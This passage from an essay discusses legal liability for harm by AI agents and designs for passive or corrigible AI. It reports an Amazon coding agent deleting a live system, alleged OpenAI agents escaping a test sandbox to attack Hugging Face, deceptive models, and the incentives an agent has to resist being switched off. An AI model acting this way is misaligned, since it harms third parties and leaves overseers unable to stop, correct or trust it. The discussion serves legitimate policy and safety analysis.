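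The third model is the dangerous animal. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a tiger pays for the harm it does even if the cage was sound. The keeper of a dog or other domestic animal pays without proof of carelessness only if the keeper knew it was dangerous, though many places now have stricter rules for dog bites. If the agent is like a tiger, the butcher wins against its keeper without having to prove carelessness. If it is like a dog, the result depends on whether the keeper knew that it would interfere with other people's property.

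Unlike a dog's bite, which reveals something about one dog, an agent's misconduct reveals something about every copy of the model, so one published incident could put thousands of users on notice. It is also unclear who the keeper is. The florist gave the agent its task and its access to the building, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, only the developer can retrain it or withdraw it from everyone.

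| Model | Whom the butcher sues | What the butcher has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective product | The developer | A reasonable alternative design would have prevented the loss | Saying when a rare harmful choice is a defect |
| Employee | The florist | The agent was doing its job and fell short of reasonable conduct | The florist can't train or discipline the agent |
| Dangerous animal | The keeper | Such systems are dangerous, or the keeper knew that this one was | The florist and the developer share control |

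The animal and employee models were made for harm caused by someone or something acting on its own, while the product model was made mostly for harm caused by passive objects. All three still make a person or a company pay for the harm.

Mukherjee and Chang doubt that anyone can divide responsibility neatly. They argue that if an AI were a mere tool, all its output would be attributable to the user, and if it were fully autonomous, the output would be its own. Agents fall between these cases, and the human and machine contributions may be impossible to separate. Courts already handle a similar problem among people through joint and several liability, which applies in some kinds of case. Under this rule, the butcher could recover the full £4,000 from either the florist or the developer, and those two could then argue about their shares. This protects the victim, but it can be hard on a small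 business that happens to be easier to sue.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known attempt to blame a machine involved a much simpler system. In 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket, but according to another page on the site, the airline did not give refunds for completed travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

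The tribunal found for Moffatt in February 2024 and awarded about C$650 in damages. In a passage quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the tribunal said the airline was suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers, as it was for the rest of the site.

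Comparing the chatbot to a web page was reasonable because the chatbot only supplied text. The comparison would fit badly if the chatbot had cancelled another passenger's seat to make room for Moffatt, but the airline would have no better excuse. The airline had offered its customers the system without taking reasonable care over what the system told them, and that would be a reason to hold the airline liable however the system worked.

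### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has written a similar principle into its civil code. *Assembly Bill No. 316*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Industry groups opposed the bill. TechNet, a technology lobby, said it would remove arguments about foreseeability and could create strict liability for any harm involving AI. The Assembly committee replied that the bill left the grounds of liability unchanged and removed only a theoretical defence, which no one appeared to have used in California. But the committee also quoted another committee's view that the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably.

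The final text doesn't go that far. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316*, a later analysis for the Senate, Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified the Act's effect on other defences and evidence. A defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The florist could not defend herself by saying the agent acted alone, but she could argue that nobody in her position would have expected it to touch the butcher's freezer. The developer would find that harder to argue because of its test results. Unpredictability therefore still matters under the Act, and courts will have to decide when an argument about foreseeability becomes the forbidden argument about autonomy.

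The Act places responsibility on people without deciding whether AI is passive. It defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", which covers both a spam filter and a group of agents that can hack. The committee's analysis called AI systems "tools used by human beings", but it also described systems that undermine human control by deception. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, but the bill didn't depend on doing so. A legislature can make a keeper liable for harm done by a tiger without claiming that the tiger is a tool. Likewise, a ruling that a company must pay for what its AI did doesn't show that anyone at the company made the decision.

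### "User error, not AI error"

Air Canada tried to blame its software, but Amazon has defended its own. In December 2025 an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division use to track their spending, in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

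Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. A senior employee quoted by GeekWire called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

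These accounts are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible, and Amazon was responsible for them, so its explanation is enough to decide who answers for the outage. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the permissions don't explain why the system was deleted, since an engineer with the same access might have made a small repair instead.

Amazon also sells Kiro, so it had a commercial reason to defend the tool. If the agent deleted a customer's system, Amazon's reasoning would put the loss on the customer. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which was not mandatory before the incidents, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. This change suggests that Amazon took the agent's part in the outage more seriously than its statement implied.

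A similar dispute followed in March. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. Whatever the reason for the deletion, such records matter because a rule that holds keepers liable for dangers they knew about works only if somebody records those dangers.

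### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable". Both claims can be true. Nobody could have predicted that the agents would choose Hugging Face, but a company that tested hacking agents without their usual safeguards in a flawed sandbox could foresee that some of them might attack someone.

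The complaint's argument depends on the agents not being passive. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act deceptively and adversarially to complete their tasks, and that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment. Testing an inert program carelessly is a minor fault, but a developer owes more care the more its system acts by itself, so evidence of autonomy strengthens the case against OpenAI.

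No court has ruled on these allegations. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but this supports the claim of foreseeability only if enough of those incidents came before July. An OpenAI spokesman said that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair objection to the choice of defendant, but it doesn't help OpenAI on foreseeability, because it is hard to argue that a danger known to every major laboratory was unforeseeable.

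The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large. It wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices, and it isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face. This suits AI testing better than a claim for damages because a judge can act before anyone else is harmed.

Even so, a court order takes months, and someone may need to stop an agent within minutes. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that American law doesn't yet settle who has the authority to halt a running AI system. He had two language models classify about 1,200 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. He also surveyed 40 laws and other governance instruments from several countries and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Where someone could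 have stopped an agent but didn't, the missing element was more often technical than legal. For example, the landlord of the florist's building might have had the right to shut the agent out on Saturday afternoon but no way to do it.

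## Can AI systems be built to stay passive?

Courts can decide who pays after an agent causes harm, but engineers might prevent some of that harm by building AI with the properties of a passive artifact, or at least the most important ones.

### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group working on the safety of future AI, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He argued that it could instead work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument.

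Karnofsky divided the work of both tools and agents into two steps. First, the program calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. Then an agent carries out that action, while a tool describes it to the user, with its likely results and the alternatives. Programmers can write the two steps separately, so he thought they could nearly always replace "execute" with "explain". He expected even AI with general, human-level abilities to work as a tool by default.

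Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Institute, answered him in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He pointed out that Karnofsky's sketch left four hard parts unexplained: working out what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining the plan. If the tool recommended a DNA sequence and predicted that the resulting protein would cure cancer, biologists might be unable to confirm this by studying the sequence and have to take it on trust.

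If the designers then require explanations people can understand, the program has to model its users and choose words by their effect on them. In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a reader's comment, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

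The program in this example only displays text, but it still steers events through its user. Whether a real tool would do this depends on how its designers score its output. Google Maps scores routes, not the driver's reactions, so Karnofsky was right about it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers for their effect on the reader and can teach a chatbot to flatter.

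Yudkowsky also denied that most software works like Google Maps. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its own stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that ask for approval because those are the ones they deal with.

### Separate services and missing ingredients

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as one rational mind with goals. He proposed that people could avoid building a single powerful agent by getting the same abilities from many services, each with a bounded task. One service might design a bridge, another look for weaknesses in the design and another estimate its cost, while engineers decide what to build. Each service would stop once it had delivered its result.

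But people can connect services. If software sends each bridge design to the testing service, returns the faults to the design service and orders the steel once the tests succeed, the whole system steers towards a finished bridge, although no single service does.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Developers could build AI with only one or two of these traits. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is very capable but narrow, and it doesn't act. A self-driving car acts by itself but only drives. A chatbot without tools can discuss almost anything but does nothing between questions.

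Leaving out autonomy is the easiest of these restrictions to undo, because anyone who can run a general chatbot can connect it to tools. Turning AlphaFold into a general agent would take an entirely new system. Leaving out generality is therefore a stronger safeguard, though it also gives up more of what people want from AI.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, wants to build general, highly capable AI without goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world, so removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control of AI. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities.

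Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses them to answer questions. Suppose a factory plans to release a chemical into a river, and two theories fit the evidence equally well. One gives an 80% chance of poisoning the river and the other gives zero. A system that settles on a single theory might estimate no risk. Scientist AI would average the two and estimate a 40% risk, so a safeguard that blocks any action with a risk above 5% would stop the release.

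The design is also meant to avoid copying people's aims. Language models learn to continue human text, including text by liars and schemers. Scientist AI's training data would record as fact that an author made a claim, but leave open whether the claim is true. The system could then learn that people lie, and why, without learning to lie itself.

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offered a mathematical argument for its safety in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their main requirement is that training must never reward a prediction for what happens after people use it. *Discovering Agents* defines agents by their sensitivity to consequences, and a predictor that was never rewarded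 for the consequences of its predictions should have no incentive to influence them.

They then prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause a given harm with more than a set probability even with a safeguard checking its answers:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups by how far they are from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

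Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan would need many wrong safety judgements that fit together. If a plan needed 12 such errors, and each were an independent accident with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 12 happening together would be one in a trillion. But a hidden goal could cause all 12 at once, so the argument also depends on training not favouring predictors with hidden goals. This is the reason for the rule about rewards, and it is a good one.

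The theorem also covers only the predictor, not misuse, mistakes due to missing data, or agents that people build around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe how easily someone could build such an agent by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers. The combined system would then have a goal, even though the predictor still would not. They suggest that another copy of Scientist AI could check each question and answer for danger, but add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

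The table shows what each design would restore if it worked as intended.

| Design | Inertness | Goal-lessness | Predictability | Non-resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Yes: it only displays results | Disputed: it may choose words for their effect | No: people want answers they couldn't forecast | Mostly: it could resist only by persuasion |
| Separate services | Mostly: each one stops when its task ends | No, but each goal is narrow | Better: a narrow task is easier to test | Mostly: a service gains little by running on |
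| AI without autonomy | Yes, until someone adds it | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| AI without generality | No: a self-driving car keeps driving | No, but the goal is narrow | Better, for the same reason as services | Mostly: it knows little about its overseers |
| Scientist AI | Yes: it only answers questions | Yes, if training works as planned | Partly: each question has one best answer, which users don't know beforehand | Yes: adaptive resistance requires a goal |

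### Do tools turn into agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't be content with tools, because agents are faster and learn better.

Requiring a person to approve each action limits how much a faster AI system can speed up the work. Suppose a program prepares an order in six minutes and a manager takes four minutes to approve it. Even if the program became instantaneous, each order would still take four minutes instead of ten, so the pair could never work more than 2.5 times as fast. As the program gets faster, the manager accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay. The manager's review may also stop improving the results. Strong chess players once improved on a computer's suggestions, but Branwen reports that by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games between human-computer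 teams.

Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program that chooses which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more from the same computing power than one that takes whatever people give it. An agent can also decline to act, so it can do everything a tool can do and more. This is a good argument that agents will be more capable, but whether people will prefer them also depends on the harm they do. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption.

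Companies' actions in 2025 and 2026 support the prediction about demand. In February 2025 Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents. By the autumn of 2026 agents were shopping for people, booking their gym classes and changing Amazon's live systems. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from executing, since the same model can run as a chatbot or as an agent. But he was wrong to expect tools to remain the default.

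These cases don't measure how much work people have handed over or show that tools are disappearing. Amazon's stricter reviews after the outage linked to its coding agent Kiro suggest that some incentives also favour human approval. If courts make developers pay for the damage their agents do, the price of agents will rise and tools will become more competitive.

Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*. Public money could produce a Scientist AI that no company would have funded, though companies could still build agents.

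### Corrigibility and the off-switch game

If people are going to build agents anyway, they could try to build ones that accept correction, which AI safety researchers call corrigible. Corrigibility covers only one of the four passive properties, non-resistance to control. A corrigible agent could still work for days by itself, pursue a goal and surprise its owner, as long as it let people stop or change it.

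Building an AI system that stays passive is hard because a robot with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove this reason by adjusting an agent's goal so that it would lose nothing by being shut down. At best, they got an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent has no reason to resist its owner or to keep the switch working.

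In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2016) look for a positive reason for a robot to let a person switch it off. Their robot aims to benefit a particular person but is unsure what would benefit her. It has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

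Suppose a robot estimates a 0.6 probability that an action is worth +10 to its user and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the user always judges correctly, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Her decision gives the robot information it lacks, so the robot does better by leaving her able to switch it off.

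Now suppose she makes the wrong choice one time in five. She allows a good action 80% of the time, for an average gain of 8, and a bad one 20% of the time, for an average loss of 4. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 4 = 3.2, which is still the best option. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it expects 8 from deferring and 10 from acting, so it bypasses her.

| Robot's belief | Overseer | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
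|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure the action is good | Never errs | −2 | 0 | **6** |
| 60% sure the action is good | Errs one time in five | −2 | 0 | **3.2** |
| Certain the action is good | Errs one time in five | **10** | 0 | 8 |

The same payoffs determine how confident the robot can become before it stops deferring. If it believes the action has probability p of being good, acting is worth 30p − 20. Deferring to an overseer who errs one time in five is worth 12p − 4, which is better than acting as long as p is below 16/18, or about 89%. If the overseer errs only one time in a hundred, the limit rises to about 99.5%. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the overseer must be for it to keep deferring.

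Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this goal never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and gains if it thinks the action might be either good or bad. They also show that a robot with no doubt about what the person wants will defer only if the person never makes mistakes. Sometimes the robot should ignore the off switch. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child shut it off.

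*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the result to people who are imperfect at reasoning and at communicating their wishes. It proves that with such people, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about their wishes. Uncertainty isn't enough by itself. In the example above, a robot that is 95% sure is still uncertain, but it expects 8.5 from acting and 7.4 from deferring to the overseer who errs one time in five.

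Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that added doubt reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general agents. They also warn that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

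The game differs most from the agents of 2026 in the robot's goal, which is to benefit the person. When she reaches for the switch, the robot learns that it was probably about to do harm. Most of OpenAI's agents in July were trying to get a good score on a test. For an agent with that goal, a person who intervenes is an obstacle, and uncertainty about her wishes gives it no reason to stop. Claude Mythos 5, which explained away signs that its target was real, was more like the overconfident robot. Developers would have to train a model both to share the robot's goal and to be uncertain about what people want, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably.

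### The danger of perfect obedience

If developers built an agent that did exactly what its user wanted and always stopped when told, the comparison with a knife would be much better than it is today, because the user would have chosen any harm the agent did. But some users would choose harm, and the agent could supply them with expertise, a plan and labour, which a knife cannot.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this trade-off for future AI that is better than people at every kind of intellectual work. They think such a system might take power from humanity if it pursued the wrong goals. If it reliably pursued its operators' goals, a small group could use it to dominate everyone else. Misuse on that scale requires a controllable system, so research that makes AI easier to control can reduce misalignment but also increase the risk of misuse.

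Developers currently train models on human ratings to make them follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with access to a model's weights can use the same methods to remove the refusals. Corrigibility has a similar weakness, because an agent that lets its developer change its goals may also let someone who steals it change them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that reducing an AI system's agency also involves a trade-off. A highly capable agent with a firm goal of preventing misuse might resist a criminal, but a system without goals can't. Scientist AI, for example, would not itself refuse a question about making a pathogen, so it needs a safeguard that withholds dangerous answers. For weaker systems, they reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because more agency lets a criminal do more damage with such a tool.

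They deny that this is a strict dilemma. If an AI system served everybody's interests, its operators could not use it to exploit anyone. The risk also depends on whether a system follows its operators' wishes as they change or only shares their present goals. A would-be dictator's plans would change over a long campaign, so he would need a system that follows his changing wishes.

The trade-off also looks less severe if one distinguishes refusing a task from resisting control. An agent that won't help with a poisoning can still let its user switch it off, because in both cases the agent does nothing. Developers could therefore let any user stop an agent but let very few people change its goals. This would protect the public from most users, but not from those few people or a government that coerces them.

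Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore place more emphasis on laws and institutions, which can often reduce both risks together. They recommend outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm, and measures that slow competitive races. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge because it lets independent researchers study the model and keeps a few companies from monopolising it, but also lets anyone retrain it to obey.
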